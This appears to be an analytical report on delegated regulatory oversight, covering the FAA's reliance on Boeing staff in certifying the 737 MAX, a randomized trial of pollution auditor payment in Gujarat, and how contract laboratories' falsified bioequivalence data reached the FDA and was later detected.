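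The Special Committee took a more favorable view of delegation than the other investigations. Its five aviation experts reported in January 2020 that the system was "appropriate and effective," that the FAA and Boeing had followed the certification process, and that the FAA had chosen its level of involvement appropriately. They warned against dismantling the system, citing a fall in the American air carrier fatality rate from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in fiscal year 1996 to 0.6 in fiscal year 2019. Both MAX crashes happened in fiscal year 2019, but the rate excludes them because the airlines were foreign.

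The panel called its approach "collaborative, not investigatory." It relied heavily on briefings from the FAA and Boeing, and its instructions excluded a technical evaluation of the airplane or of the assumptions behind the safety assessments. The panel's finding that the FAA and Boeing followed the process is credible, and the Department of Transportation OIG reached the same conclusion a year later. The panel's approval of the FAA's delegation choices carries less weight, because the panel did not examine the assumptions that made MCAS look safe.

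Claims Journal's *Safety Panel Says FAA Failed To Properly Review 737 Max Jet Anti-Stall* (2019) points out that JATR did not require consensus, so some of its conclusions may represent only a minority of members. JATR's view is also closer to the other panel's than it first appears, because JATR did not object to the extent of delegation in itself. In the passage AVweb quotes, it blamed the FAA's limited involvement combined with its "inadequate awareness" of MCAS.

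A rival explanation is that the FAA had weak guidance for changes to existing models. The agency relied on the manufacturer to identify significant changes. Boeing listed 12 for the MAX, and MCAS fell under the eleventh, "System revisions." FAA rules did not require anyone to test MCAS against combinations of mechanical and human failures. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) thought that MCAS used a control surface in a way the regulations had never anticipated, and that the FAA should therefore have written a formal paper analyzing that use.

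The Special Committee asked nearly everyone it interviewed whether certifying the MAX as a new type would have brought closer scrutiny or a safer airplane, and the experts consistently said no. They may well have been right, since Boeing could have described MCAS the same way on a new application, though many of them worked for the FAA or the industry and had reasons to defend existing practice. Better guidance would have helped most if it had let the FAA decide for itself what was significant.

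Concealment by Boeing explains more of the evidence, including the 2013 minutes, the unsubmitted hazard assessments and the unsent notice about the alert. It later led to a criminal charge against the company. The Department of Transportation's general counsel, Steven Bradbury, leaned toward this explanation when he wrote that certification "relies on receiving complete, candid information from manufacturers." But the FAA's test pilots knew about the redesign, so Boeing did not hide it from everyone at the agency.

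Boeing could have withheld the information under any system, but under delegation, the representative who agreed to its 2013 plan was supposed to act for the FAA. A government engineer who heard the same discussion would have learned that Boeing wanted to avoid scrutiny of MCAS, and keeping quiet would not have protected their employer.

The FAA's own errors account for the failure to pass on what the test pilots knew. The Senate Commerce Committee also found that some inspectors on the board that evaluated MAX pilot training were insufficiently trained. It said it could not determine how much such problems contributed to the certification, partly because the FAA answered its requests slowly and incompletely.

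The evidence suggests that delegation was a contributing cause. It left important information with people who had no duty to report it, and it removed a check late in the process. Even if the FAA had made the finding itself, Boeing's incomplete submissions and the agency's poor internal communication could still have led to the same mistake.

### What the FAA did after the Lion Air crash

If missing information had been the only problem, the FAA should have acted decisively once it had the information. Its actions in the months after the Lion Air crash are a partial test of this.

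On November 7, 2018, nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive to airlines. A draft had mentioned MCAS, but the FAA deleted the reference. Boeing described the system to its MAX customers three days later, after airlines had asked about it.

In December, FAA staff projected that without a fix to MCAS, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. They used the agency's standard method for assessing risk in large airplanes. The same month, Boeing told the FAA that it had not redone its failure assessments after the 2016 redesign. The FAA did not consider this a breach of its regulations.

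The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, targeted for April 12, 2019, according to Insurance Journal's *Boeing Withheld Facts on Flight-Control System Blamed for 2 Fatal Crashes* (2020). In January the agency began its first detailed analysis of MCAS, and several of its engineers said this gave them their first full picture of how the system worked. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on March 10. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

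If the fleet flew for 30 years, to take a round number, the projected 15 crashes would average one every two years, with fewer at first because few MAXs were in service. Another crash before April could therefore have seemed unlikely. But the MAX had already crashed once in its first 17 months of service, when the fleet was still small. Although one crash is too few to establish a rate, it was a reason to distrust a reassuring short-term estimate.

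The FAA's own assessment makes it hard to fully accept its repeated claim that it lacked the data to justify grounding the airplane. By December, the agency knew of a fatal crash and a suspected cause, and it had projected thousands of deaths if nobody fixed the fault. It was relying on the repair being ready before another sensor failed in the same way.

The House Committee found no evidence that Boeing had given the FAA the 10-second simulator result. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told House staff a year after the assessment that he was unfamiliar with its details, which suggests that it had not fully reached the top of the agency.

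The FAA's decision not to ground the MAX in December 2018 weakens the claim that better information would have prevented the crashes, but doesn't disprove it. Grounding airplanes already in service is much harder than withholding approval from a design. The same officials might still have insisted on a second sensor in 2016 if someone had told them how much depended on the first.

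## How employment and payment shape delegated findings

Boeing's authorized representatives acted for the FAA, but Boeing paid their salaries, supervised them and decided whether to promote them. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure called this an inherent conflict of interest. A representative who delayed an approval might be doing what the FAA wanted but displeasing the Boeing managers who reviewed their performance.

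A manager can create this pressure without ordering anyone to approve an unsafe part. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021) describes how Richard Kucera, an engineer at GE Aviation, was responsible for running conformity tests on engines for the FAA. GE also made him responsible for getting the engines ready to pass, so to fail one he would have had to find fault with his own work. He said holding both responsibilities "would cross a line that should not be crossed."

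Retaliation is hard to prove because a bad review can reflect either bad work or a manager's resentment, and the company holds most of the evidence that would show which. The engineers' union SPEEA (2024) said that two members of Boeing's ODA unit had received career-damaging performance reviews after resisting heavy pressure from the company. Boeing told Fortune (2024) that its investigators had interviewed more than a dozen witnesses and found no retaliation. Boeing refused to give the union the report it had sent to the FAA.

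### What the older designees had to lose

Boeing also paid many of the DERs who did this work before ODA, so salary alone cannot explain any difference between the two systems. But the FAA appointed each DER individually. One former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times, in an interview the House Committee quotes, that DERs knew "we'd lose our livelihood if we didn't maintain the integrity" of deciding as the FAA would. The engineer said this check no longer existed.

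In *Aircraft Certification Service Considerations for Addressing Shortfalls*, the FAA engineer Mike Dostert describes how the agency chose DERs. Boeing recommended a candidate, and FAA engineers assessed the candidate's technical skill, grasp of the regulations and ethical behavior before granting any authority. They gave some DERs more authority than others.

The FAA rarely carried out its threat to remove designees. It became concerned about one designated engineering representative's work in 1997 but did not end his appointment until January 2001. It also dismissed a pilot examiner who had given applicants the answers to their tests, and then had to defend the decision in a federal appeals court. The FAA could still act against a representative under Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), but its engineers had less routine contact with representatives and so less chance to limit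 what someone could approve before resorting to dismissal.

Dostert reports that the manager of General Electric's ODA said FAA managers in New England had also discouraged that contact, asking that representatives not call because the office was too short-staffed to answer questions.

Dostert credits the DER system with the success of the 757, 767 and 777, and blames ODA for the troubles of the 787 and the MAX. Five airplanes are too few to show that the oversight system made the difference, and the technology changed along with it. He was also campaigning for the FAA to take back much of its authority and hire 100 more safety engineers. His account of how the agency picked DERs is more useful than his comparison of the results.

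### Boeing's surveys of its representatives

In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its representatives about undue pressure. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House Committee. More than 520 people took part, and 39 percent of the representatives who responded perceived potential undue pressure. Of those, 80 percent had encountered it more than once. Twenty-nine percent of respondents worried about consequences for reporting it. In their comments, respondents blamed heavy workloads, schedules and the confusion of serving as both an FAA representative and a Boeing expert.

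The committee's staff sometimes write that the 39 percent had "experienced" undue pressure, which is a stronger claim than that they perceived potential pressure. The staff also do not report how many people Boeing invited. If Boeing asked all of its roughly 1,500 representatives, about a third replied, and people with complaints may have been more likely to reply. The survey did not link pressure to any particular finding, so it cannot show that a representative approved something on the MAX that they would otherwise have rejected.

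Even if only those 520 people had anything to report, about 200 representatives perceived pressure on their work for the government. When House members asked Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, about the 39 percent, he replied that 97 percent of those surveyed understood how to report undue pressure. But people can know how to report pressure and still be afraid to, as 29 percent said they were.

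Boeing repeated the exercise after the crashes. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce* gives the 2019 and 2022 results:

| Survey | Who ran it | Responses | Perceived pressure or interference | Feared consequences for reporting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | Boeing | More than 520 people | 39% | 29% |
| 2019 | Boeing | 60% of about 1,000 | 40.1% | 37.1% |
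| May 2022 | Integrity Lab, hired by Boeing | 71% of about 1,000 | 13.9% | 24.1% |

The Spokesman-Review puts the 2019 figure for pressure at 44 percent. The fall by 2022 is large on either number, but some of it may come from the wording, because an outside firm ran the 2022 survey and worked with the FAA on new questions. Fear of retaliation fell much less than reported interference did. The FAA ran its own survey between the two, from May to July 2021. Alan Levin reported in *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA* that 35 percent of the Boeing employees the agency asked raised conflicts of interest and a lack of independence.

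Pressure does not always produce a wrong finding. The FAA accused Boeing of pressuring or interfering with unit members at its South Carolina factory between September 2018 and May 2019, and again during an inspection of a 787 in February 2020. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the FAA also said that the unit had still done its job properly and that the airplanes were safe when it issued their certificates. Some people resist pressure, but a regulator that relies on unit members depends on the person reviewing the critical system being one who does.

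### The 2015 settlement

The FAA knew about the conflict of interest before it certified the MAX. In December 2015 it settled 13 enforcement cases with Boeing, many of them about manufacturing problems the company had failed to correct. Boeing paid $12 million and faced up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement. According to the House Committee, the investigations that led to the settlement had found that Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA were representing Boeing instead.

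Under the FAA's *Settlement Agreement* (2015), the ODA unit's lead administrator and deputy "will not advocate for" Boeing as the applicant when dealing with the FAA on specific compliance issues. Boeing also agreed to consider compliance, and the FAA's opinion, when evaluating managers with substantial FAA responsibilities. This second promise addressed the problem more directly because it gave the FAA a small say in Boeing managers' careers.

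But the ban on advocacy covered two people out of about 1,500, and the agreement let the lead administrator hold other jobs at Boeing. During the MAX program, the administrator was also Boeing's vice president for safety, security and compliance. The House Committee cites a letter that the deputy sent to the FAA's training evaluators in January 2019, three months after the Lion Air crash, in connection with Boeing's proposal that pilots receive only the lowest level of training on MCAS. The letter did not necessarily break the agreement, because training requirements may not count as a "specific compliance issue." But it suggests that the ban did little to stop the unit's leaders from presenting Boeing's case.

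### Pressure inside the FAA

Many FAA safety staff believed that outside pressure affected safety decisions, although a government salary should make the agency's engineers harder to pressure. The MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit research contractor, surveyed the staff between October 2019 and February 2020, and also ran 25 focus groups and interviewed 17 executives and union leaders. In the service that certifies aircraft, most respondents faulted the FAA's delegation, and 56 percent believed that outside pressure, for instance from industry, got in the way of safety decisions. Across all the safety staff surveyed, nearly half disagreed that the FAA based its safety decisions on data regardless of external pressure.

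Only 1,814 of the 7,147 people MITRE surveyed responded, and their answers were mixed. Sixty-nine percent felt comfortable reporting safety concerns, but 49 percent said they did not report them because nobody would act. Some respondents seem to have agreed with both statements, perhaps because they trusted their immediate manager but not the people above. According to World of Aviation, many respondents told MITRE that companies took disputes to senior FAA leaders or to Congress when staff opposed them.

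The House Committee described two disputes that show what this could look like. The first concerned the cable that moves the 737 MAX's rudder. When a jet engine breaks apart, fragments can burst through its casing and cut whatever is nearby. In 1989, fragments cut the hydraulic lines to a DC-10's controls, and the plane crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, killing 112 people. FAA rules require designers to minimize this hazard, and in 1997 the agency told Boeing that putting new engines on the 737 would require another review of how its controls were protected.

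Although the MAX had new engines, the FAA offered Boeing a way in 2016 to show compliance without redesigning the rudder cable. At least six of the agency's specialists refused to agree, so the question went to a safety review board. The board convened a panel of four engineers and two managers, who concluded in January 2017 that the method did not meet the regulation's minimum requirements, and the board agreed. The certification service replied that everyone had followed the rules and procedures, and two months later the FAA certified the airplane. At least 18 FAA officials, including 13 technical experts, had recommended otherwise. The rudder cable did not contribute to either MAX crash.

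The other dispute, over lightning protection on Boeing's 787, moved faster. The plane's wings are made largely of carbon fiber, which conducts electricity poorly, so Boeing had covered part of them with copper foil to spread the current from a lightning strike and keep it from igniting the fuel inside. In late 2018 Boeing decided it could do without the foil, and built about 40 sets of wings without it before the FAA had approved the change. The FAA's Boeing office rejected the change on February 22, 2019. Boeing appealed, and a week later FAA managers reversed the decision.

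In a memo that June, one FAA employee complained that managers were delegating the related safety assessment to Boeing because the agency could not "support the airplane delivery schedule." Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, saw nothing wrong with building the wings early, since Boeing could not deliver them without approval and took the financial risk. His point is correct, but FAA managers knew that the 40 finished sets also made a refusal more expensive for Boeing.

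Managers have the right to overrule specialists, who can be too cautious. The House staff also tell both stories largely from the specialists' side. The rudder case is more troubling because, by the staff's account, the managers did not address the technical objection in their reply.

In both disputes the FAA's engineers objected in writing, and one group refused to sign. Boeing's representatives raised their worries about MCAS only with colleagues at the company. A government salary seems to have made it easier to dissent, though the dissenters did not have the final decision. Moving delegated work back inside the FAA would therefore remove the pressure of being employed by the manufacturer, but the engineers doing the work could still be overruled.

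### A trial that changed who paid the auditor

The aviation evidence consists of surveys and disputes, which cannot show how much an inspector's findings depend on who pays. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that comes closer to showing this.

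Gujarat requires factories with a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor each year. The auditor measures the factory's emissions and reports them to the state's pollution regulator. The factory normally chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one the following year.

The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 factories over two years. They randomly left 240 under the usual system and put 233 under a new one, which differed in several ways:

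- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, and it was higher than factories usually paid.
- Independent technical staff returned to a random sample of factories soon after the audit to measure the same pollutants again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched these repeat measurements.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke. The repeat measurements showed that 59 percent actually did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, where someone inventing a passing result would probably put them.

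Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report a factory as compliant when it was not. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using more honest people. A separate survey at the end of the trial found that factories in the new system had cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others. This was a modest average reduction compared with how widely emissions vary between factories, and the heaviest polluters made most of it.

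The trial is strong evidence that the whole package worked, but it does not isolate the effect of payment, because every factory in the new system got random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together. The higher fee may also have mattered, since an auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of sampling has a reason to make up the numbers whoever pays. The researchers introduced the accuracy bonus for all the treated auditors at once, so comparing the two years cannot cleanly separate its effect from that of experience.

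The parts of the trial's reform may also depend on one another. An auditor whom the factory cannot dismiss has no reason to favor it, but could still invent readings without visiting if nobody checked them. If the regulator checked readings but the factory still hired the auditor, an honest auditor would risk losing clients. A government that copied only the central payment could therefore see much smaller gains than those in the trial.

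### Laboratories that sponsors choose and pay

A contract research organization (CRO) is in much the same position as a Gujarat auditor under the usual system, because a disappointed sponsor can take its next study elsewhere. A generic drug maker cannot get approval with a failed bioequivalence study, so a CRO that accurately reports a failure may disappoint its client.

The size of the Gujarat effect does not apply to drug testing. An auditor could turn a violation into a pass by recording one false number, while a laboratory would have to falsify blood measurements from many volunteers and keep them consistent, which leaves more for an inspector to find. A sponsor also has more to lose from false data than a factory did, since the FDA can withdraw approval of its drug. Despite these deterrents, the FDA has caught CROs falsifying results.

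Defenders of client-paid testing argue that laboratories are honest because they need to protect their reputations. A laboratory with dozens of clients could lose all of them in a scandal, which is far worse than annoying one sponsor with a failed study. Manufacturers make the same argument about themselves. Dostert reports hearing FAA managers say that companies would never cut corners on safety because they would not risk the company. The potential loss is large. The Senate Commerce Committee put the cost to Boeing of the MAX crashes and grounding at more than $20 billion. Fear of such a loss probably helps explain why airliners are usually so safe.

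But it did not prevent the MAX crashes, and one reason may be timing. A manager who misses a deadline hears about it that month. A crash may not happen for years, if at all, and by then the manager may have moved on. Repeat business can also reward leniency. Gujarat's auditors depended on it, and their clients wanted to pass. A reputation for accuracy brings in work only if clients value accuracy for its own sake, or if the regulator finds enough errors to make an inaccurate tester useless to clients.

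The reputation argument would be stronger if contract records showed that sponsors return to laboratories that report failed studies as often as to those that report successes, or if laboratories caught making errors quickly lost clients whose own studies were unaffected. The best test would be another trial like Gujarat's that used repeat measurements to check every auditor and varied only who paid them. If auditors paid by the factories were as accurate as those paid from the pool, regulators could worry less about who pays and spend the money on checking.

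## How falsified laboratory data reached the FDA

Since 2011 the FDA has warned drug companies about studies from six contract research organizations (CROs), one in Houston and five in India. *Data Integrity and Data Quality Issues in Abbreviated New Drug Applications* (Ren, 2026) lists all six. Regulators had inspected several of the CROs without noticing the problem.

### From a volunteer's blood to an application

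A company that wants to sell a generic drug usually submits a bioequivalence study and does not have to repeat the trials that showed the original works. The study tests whether the generic reaches the bloodstream at nearly the same rate and extent as the original. Typically, a few dozen healthy volunteers take the generic (the test product) on one occasion and the original (the reference product) on another. Staff draw blood perhaps 15 or 20 times after each dose, and a laboratory measures the concentration of the drug in each sample. For each volunteer and product, a statistician then calculates the peak concentration and the area under the curve of concentration against time, which represents total exposure to the drug.

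Several firms may share this work. Synchron Research Services, one of the six CROs, did only the laboratory work on two of the studies that the FDA later questioned. The sponsor collects the results and puts them in its application. A reviewer in the FDA's Office of Bioequivalence then decides whether the results are reliable.

For many drug trials, 21 CFR 312.52 lets a sponsor transfer any or all of its obligations under Part 312, such as monitoring the trial, to a contract research organization (CRO). The sponsor must describe the transfer in writing, and it keeps any obligation the document leaves out. A CRO that accepts an obligation must meet the same requirements as the sponsor, and the FDA can take the same action against it if it fails. An investigator can therefore use the document to find out who was supposed to do what.

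This rule does not cover every generic drug study, because Part 312 governs investigational drugs. Under 21 CFR 320.31, many bioequivalence studies that give ordinary doses of an already approved drug are exempt. The exemption requires, among other things, review by an ethics board and the volunteers' informed consent, and it excludes cell-killing cancer drugs. In an exempt study, 312.52 does not require the sponsor and the CRO to write down how they divide responsibility. They normally sign a contract, but they choose its terms.

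The FDA holds the sponsor responsible in either case. Its page of warnings, *Notifications on Data Integrity*, states that sponsors "are responsible for ensuring the integrity of their study data." Ren adds that sponsors should control quality at every stage and keep access to sites and original records. Access may not be enough, though. Synapse Labs, another of the six, told the FDA that sponsors and independent monitors had audited it without reporting anything critical.

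The FDA also inspects CROs. Its Office of Study Integrity and Surveillance sends inspectors to check how a laboratory conducted particular studies and to examine original records that the sponsor never submitted. Some inspections are routine, and others are "for cause," meaning that a reviewer or someone else has raised a specific concern. Inspectors see much more of a study than a reviewer does, but they can examine only a few studies per visit, such as the seven they reviewed at Raptim Research in 2023.

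### The test a generic has to pass

The statistician divides the result for the test product by the result for the reference product, so a ratio of 1 means the two products performed identically. To pass, the 90 percent confidence interval for that ratio must lie entirely between 0.80 and 1.25. The interval is the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well, and it narrows as the number of volunteers rises. A generic with a measured ratio of 0.82 can fail because its interval may extend below 0.80. The FDA adjusts the test for some drugs, but these are the usual limits.

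Suppose a generic delivers only 78 percent as much drug as the original, and the study is large enough to show it. For half the volunteers, someone in the laboratory replaces the blood drawn after they took the generic with blood drawn after they took the original.

| Hypothetical study | Ratio | 90% confidence interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct samples | 0.78 | 0.72–0.85 | Fails |
| Half the test samples are really reference samples | 0.88 | 0.82–0.96 | Passes |

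Statisticians average these ratios on a logarithmic scale. The half with correct samples contributes the logarithm of 0.78, which is −0.248. The other half compares the original with itself, so its ratio is 1 and it contributes 0. The average is −0.124, which converts back to a ratio of about 0.88. Both ends of the interval rise by the same factor, about 1.132, which moves the lower end just above the limit.

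The calculation assumes that the interval's width on the log scale does not change. In a real study, mixing two groups with different ratios would tend to widen it, and comparing a volunteer's blood with itself would tend to narrow it. Every number in the falsified study would still be a genuine measurement of a blood sample.

### An insider at Cetero

Cetero Research's laboratory in Houston analyzed blood for drug companies worldwide. Each batch, or run, included control samples. If the controls gave the wrong reading, the chemist was supposed to record the failure, recalibrate the machine and start again. *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market*, a ProPublica investigation published in Scientific American, reports that Cetero paid its chemists by the run, which rewarded them for skipping these steps.

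Cashton Briscoe, who operated one of the machines, believed that colleagues were reusing good control readings from one run in others. His lawyer wrote to Cetero in April 2009. On June 5 Briscoe called the FDA's Dallas office and agreed to a meeting but did not attend. Two days after the missed meeting, Cetero told the FDA that an employee had alleged misconduct and that it had hired an outside auditor. Two years later, Cetero Research (2011) said it had proactively reported its own findings, but it reported them only after Briscoe had contacted the agency.

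The FDA inspected the laboratory in May 2010 and compared its records with the electronic log of employees' key cards. The FDA (2010) found at least 1,900 instances between April 2005 and June 2009 in which technicians entered the building after they were recorded as having begun preparing samples. It also found a separate computer folder of "prep" runs, for which Cetero had no written procedure and no reliable record of which samples they contained. The FDA later concluded that staff appeared to have manipulated them to make runs pass.

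Patrick Stone, who led the inspection, had visited the laboratory many times over the previous decade. Other CROs usually gave him large amounts of paperwork on failed tests and adjustments. Cetero's files were unusually clean but often had gaps. He realized what this might mean only after speaking to Briscoe.

Marc Scheineson, Cetero's lawyer at the time, acknowledged fraud by six chemists but said there was "zero evidence" that any test result was wrong. A false start time does not by itself change a concentration, and the FDA did not show that Cetero's fraud had helped any drug pass. But because the records were false, no one could confirm that the chemists had followed the method. Cetero's auditor, quoted in Fierce Biotech's *FDA Notifies Pharmaceutical Companies that Studies Conducted by Cetero Research May Require*, considered the misconduct "significant enough to cast doubt on the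 data generated."

Before the Cetero case, the FDA had questioned data that MDS Pharma Services produced at two Canadian sites from 2000 through 2004, according to ProPublica's *Double Dose*.

### A spreadsheet and a notebook

In the autumn of 2015, inspectors at Semler Research in Bangalore found a spreadsheet on the company's server that listed pairs of volunteers whose blood samples someone had exchanged. The FDA reproduced 20 pairs from one study in its letter to the firm. Redica Systems' *The Semler Complaint Against the FDA* (2018) quotes the inspectors' description of one pair, in which blood from volunteer 41, who had taken the test product, replaced blood from volunteer 10, who had taken the reference product. This reverses the substitution in the hypothetical example, and it also pulls the ratio toward 1.

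The inspectors asked Semler to plot the drug concentrations for the listed pairs, and the curves were almost identical. Semler replied that it had measured some samples twice and that the results would not have agreed if anyone had substituted samples. This defense is weak because if someone swaps a tube before the first measurement and leaves it in place, both measurements are of the same blood and will agree.

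Semler sued the FDA for $50 million in January 2018, claiming that a rogue employee had worked with people at a competing firm to plant false data in the spreadsheet. Sabotage could explain the spreadsheet but would leave the matching curves unexplained. Semler's own consultants found no direct evidence of switching, but they saw the same patterns and could find no physiological explanation for them. The firm's poor controls also made its account hard to check, since three instruments kept no log of who had changed or deleted data. The World Health Organization, which had inspected Semler separately, concluded that the problems "cannot be ascribed to a single person or two."

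The FDA had inspected the same site in December 2013 and September 2014 without issuing any formal observations. According to Semler's complaint, earlier inspections had focused on particular products, while the 2015 team came to examine the computer systems. Redica Systems suspects that someone tipped off the agency, because the inspectors arrived before working hours and seemed to be looking for a specific file, but it admits it has no data to support this.

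Inspectors at Synchron in Ahmedabad found a similar record in November 2019. In one study of 72 people, the FDA identified 16 pairs of volunteers with nearly identical concentrations over time. A loose notebook listed 14 of those pairs. The last entry had a note that appeared to mean "batch failure," and it matched the only failed batch Synchron had reported for the study.

Synchron said the employee in charge of the freezers had used the notebook to track samples that needed repeat analysis. The FDA checked this against the laboratory's records and found that samples from 66 volunteers had needed it, but the page listed only 28 numbers, and the employee had not retrieved the relevant samples for 13 of them. Synchron never explained why the numbers were in pairs.

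### Patterns in the numbers

The FDA found no such list at Panexcell Clinical Lab in Navi Mumbai, which it inspected the same week as Synchron. The evidence was in the results. When inspectors asked each firm to analyze the two parts of a suspect study separately, both parts failed, although the combined study had passed. The figures are for peak concentration:

| Study | Ratio in first group | Ratio in second group | Ratio for everyone | 90% confidence interval for everyone |
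|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panexcell, 24 volunteers | 71.3% | 141.8% | 100.5% | 86.9–116.3% |
| Synchron, 72 volunteers | 135.6% | 73.5% | 103.5% | 90.3–118.6% |

In each study, one group's ratio is close to the inverse of the other's. In Panexcell's study, for example, the first group's ratio was 0.713 and the other's was 1.418, the inverse of which is 0.705. Swapping the test and reference samples in one group would produce this pattern, because it inverts that group's ratio, so the two errors cancel out.

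Panexcell said the drug was highly variable and that an unusual grouping could occur by chance. The FDA answered that high variability should be spread across the whole study, making a clean split between the first 12 volunteers and the next 12 less likely. Any single odd pattern calls for caution, because a search of enough studies will find some by chance, but the FDA raised similar concerns about 11 more Panexcell studies and six more at Synchron. It also looked at other laboratories' studies of some of the same drugs and did not find the pattern.

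The closeness of the matches also makes them strong evidence. Laboratories generally accept two measurements of the same sample as consistent if they differ by no more than 20 percent. Many of the suspicious pairs met that standard at most time points, so blood from two people agreed about as closely as two measurements of one sample.

Spanish inspectors found irregularities at Synapse Labs in Pune, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) recommended suspending medicines that relied on the firm's studies. The FDA then "followed the EMA's lead," according to Citeline's *US FDA Deems Synapse’s Clinical Trials ‘Unacceptable’*. It also did its own analysis and found problems in five studies that sponsors had submitted to it.

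In one of these studies, of an iron product, Synapse dosed the volunteers in four groups. The first three groups had ratios of 1.18, 1.36 and 1.22 for total iron exposure, and their combined results fell outside the limits. The fourth had a ratio of 0.83, and adding it brought the study within the limits. In another study, Synapse replaced valid measurements with different numbers from a repeat analysis. The study would have failed with the original measurements. Laboratories sometimes have good reasons to repeat a measurement, but a laboratory that sees both results before choosing between them can pick the one that passes.

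Raptim Research in Navi Mumbai tested skin creams and similar products by measuring how much drug passed through pieces of donated human skin. In its letter to the firm, the FDA (2025) described nearly identical results from supposedly different donors in different studies. Raptim ran two of the studies about a month apart for different sponsors. The agency concluded that Raptim had apparently reused skin samples whose results it already knew. Neither sponsor could have noticed this from its own data, because only Raptim and the FDA had both sets of results.

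Inspectors also worried that Raptim was repeating blood measurements until it got the results it wanted. They had raised similar concerns in 2019. The FDA rejected all of the skin studies but decided to review the blood studies case by case.

Panexcell, Synapse and Raptim all responded partly by removing the suspicious data and recalculating. The studies usually still passed, which the firms took as a sign that nobody had a reason to cheat. That argument would be fair if the suspicious results were isolated mistakes, but if someone falsified them, the same person may have falsified other results more carefully, and the recalculations would still include those.

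### Why reviewers accepted the data

Some of the misconduct left no trace in the application. An FDA reviewer had no access to Cetero's key-card log or its folder of "prep" runs, and could not know that a tube labeled with one volunteer's number held another's blood. The usual quality checks would not have revealed whose blood was in the tube, because control samples test only whether the machine measures accurately, and repeat analysis tests only whether it gives the same answer twice.

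The submitted data contained other evidence, but reviewers would have needed to look for it. Each of the 72 volunteers in Synchron's study had two concentration profiles, one for each product, which makes 144 profiles and 10,296 possible pairs, too many to compare by eye. A reviewer who followed the normal method would calculate the overall ratio and find that it passed.

Reviewers also judged applications one at a time, and the FDA's filing system made it hard to connect them. Most of the agency's records were on paper, and after the Cetero inspections it could not tell from them which applications depended on the laboratory's work. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug center, said the agency had to ask the drug companies.

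Unlike the FAA's engineers, who had an incomplete description of MCAS, FDA reviewers had what looked like a complete study. Reading its conclusions more carefully would not have exposed a swapped sample.

### How long it took

| CRO | Main route to discovery | Affected studies | Inspection | Public notice | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cetero | Insider | April 2005 to June 2010 | May and December 2010 | July 26, 2011 | Nearly 15 months from first inspection |
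| Semler | Spreadsheet found on inspection | Before the inspection | September 29 to October 9, 2015 | April 20, 2016 | About 6 months |
| Panexcell | Statistical comparison during inspection | Before the inspection | November 18–22, 2019 | September 16, 2021 | About 22 months |
| Synchron | Statistical comparison and notebook found on inspection | Before the inspection | November 18–22, 2019 | September 16, 2021 | About 22 months |
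| Synapse | Foreign regulators, then statistical comparison | Before February 2024 | By Spanish regulators, before February 2024 | June 18, 2024 | About 4 months from the FDA's first letter |
| Raptim | Statistical comparison after inspection | Before the last inspection | March 2019 and April 24–28, 2023 | March 28, 2025 | About 23 months from last inspection |

At Cetero, more than six years passed between the earliest false records and the public notice. For the other CROs, the time between study and inspection is harder to measure, because the FDA redacted the names of the studies from its letters as confidential.

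Giving a firm accused of fraud a fair chance to reply takes time, but the letters suggest that this accounts for less than half the delay. The FDA waited almost 16 months after inspecting Panexcell and Synchron before it formally asked them to explain the data. They answered within a month, and the public notice followed five months later. The FDA took more than 15 months to send Raptim the same kind of letter. The pandemic may have slowed the earlier cases but does not explain the delay in Raptim's.

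Part of that time went into analyzing more studies, which strengthened the eventual findings. Meanwhile, sponsors unaware of the inspectors' concerns could keep hiring the same laboratories and submitting their results.

### What the FDA has changed

Statistical screening is the most useful change for catching swapped samples. According to Ren, who helps run one of the FDA's bioequivalence divisions, reviewers now use software to look for near-identical profiles and unusual trends. They also compare the results with studies of the same drug at other sites, check how often the laboratory repeated measurements, and ask the applicant to explain anything odd. If the explanation is poor, they can request a for-cause inspection.

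In one case from an unnamed laboratory, the test product's peak concentration was 2.86 times the reference's in one group of volunteers and 0.32 times in another group a week later. The sponsor offered to repeat the study elsewhere but did not explain the difference. When reviewers looked at the laboratory's other work, they found drugs that had passed there in small studies after failing in larger ones at another contract research organization. This is suspicious because a larger study normally has a narrower confidence interval and a better chance of passing.

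Older FDA rules guard against a different kind of substitution. They require the testing site to keep samples of both the generic and the original drug for at least five years, so that the agency can check what the volunteers were supposed to take. The FDA introduced the rules in the 1990s, after some generic manufacturers were found to have tested the original drug and presented it as their own. The retained samples can expose that substitution, but they cannot show whether a laboratory later switched the volunteers' blood samples.

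In April 2024 the FDA issued nonbinding draft guidance on data integrity in these studies. It says records should identify who made them, be legible and accurate, be made at the time of the work, and be kept in their original form or as a verified copy. Cetero's preparation times and Synchron's loose notebook did not meet these standards. Better records make honest mistakes easier to trace and force a dishonest employee to forge more.

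In September 2025, the FDA also published E6(R3), a revised international guideline on good clinical practice. Under the guideline, a sponsor that hires another firm should oversee the work and remains ultimately responsible for the reliability of the data. The previous version also gave the sponsor ultimate responsibility, so this principle already applied during most of the cases since 2016. The new version emphasizes oversight of contractors more, which will help only if sponsors know what to check.

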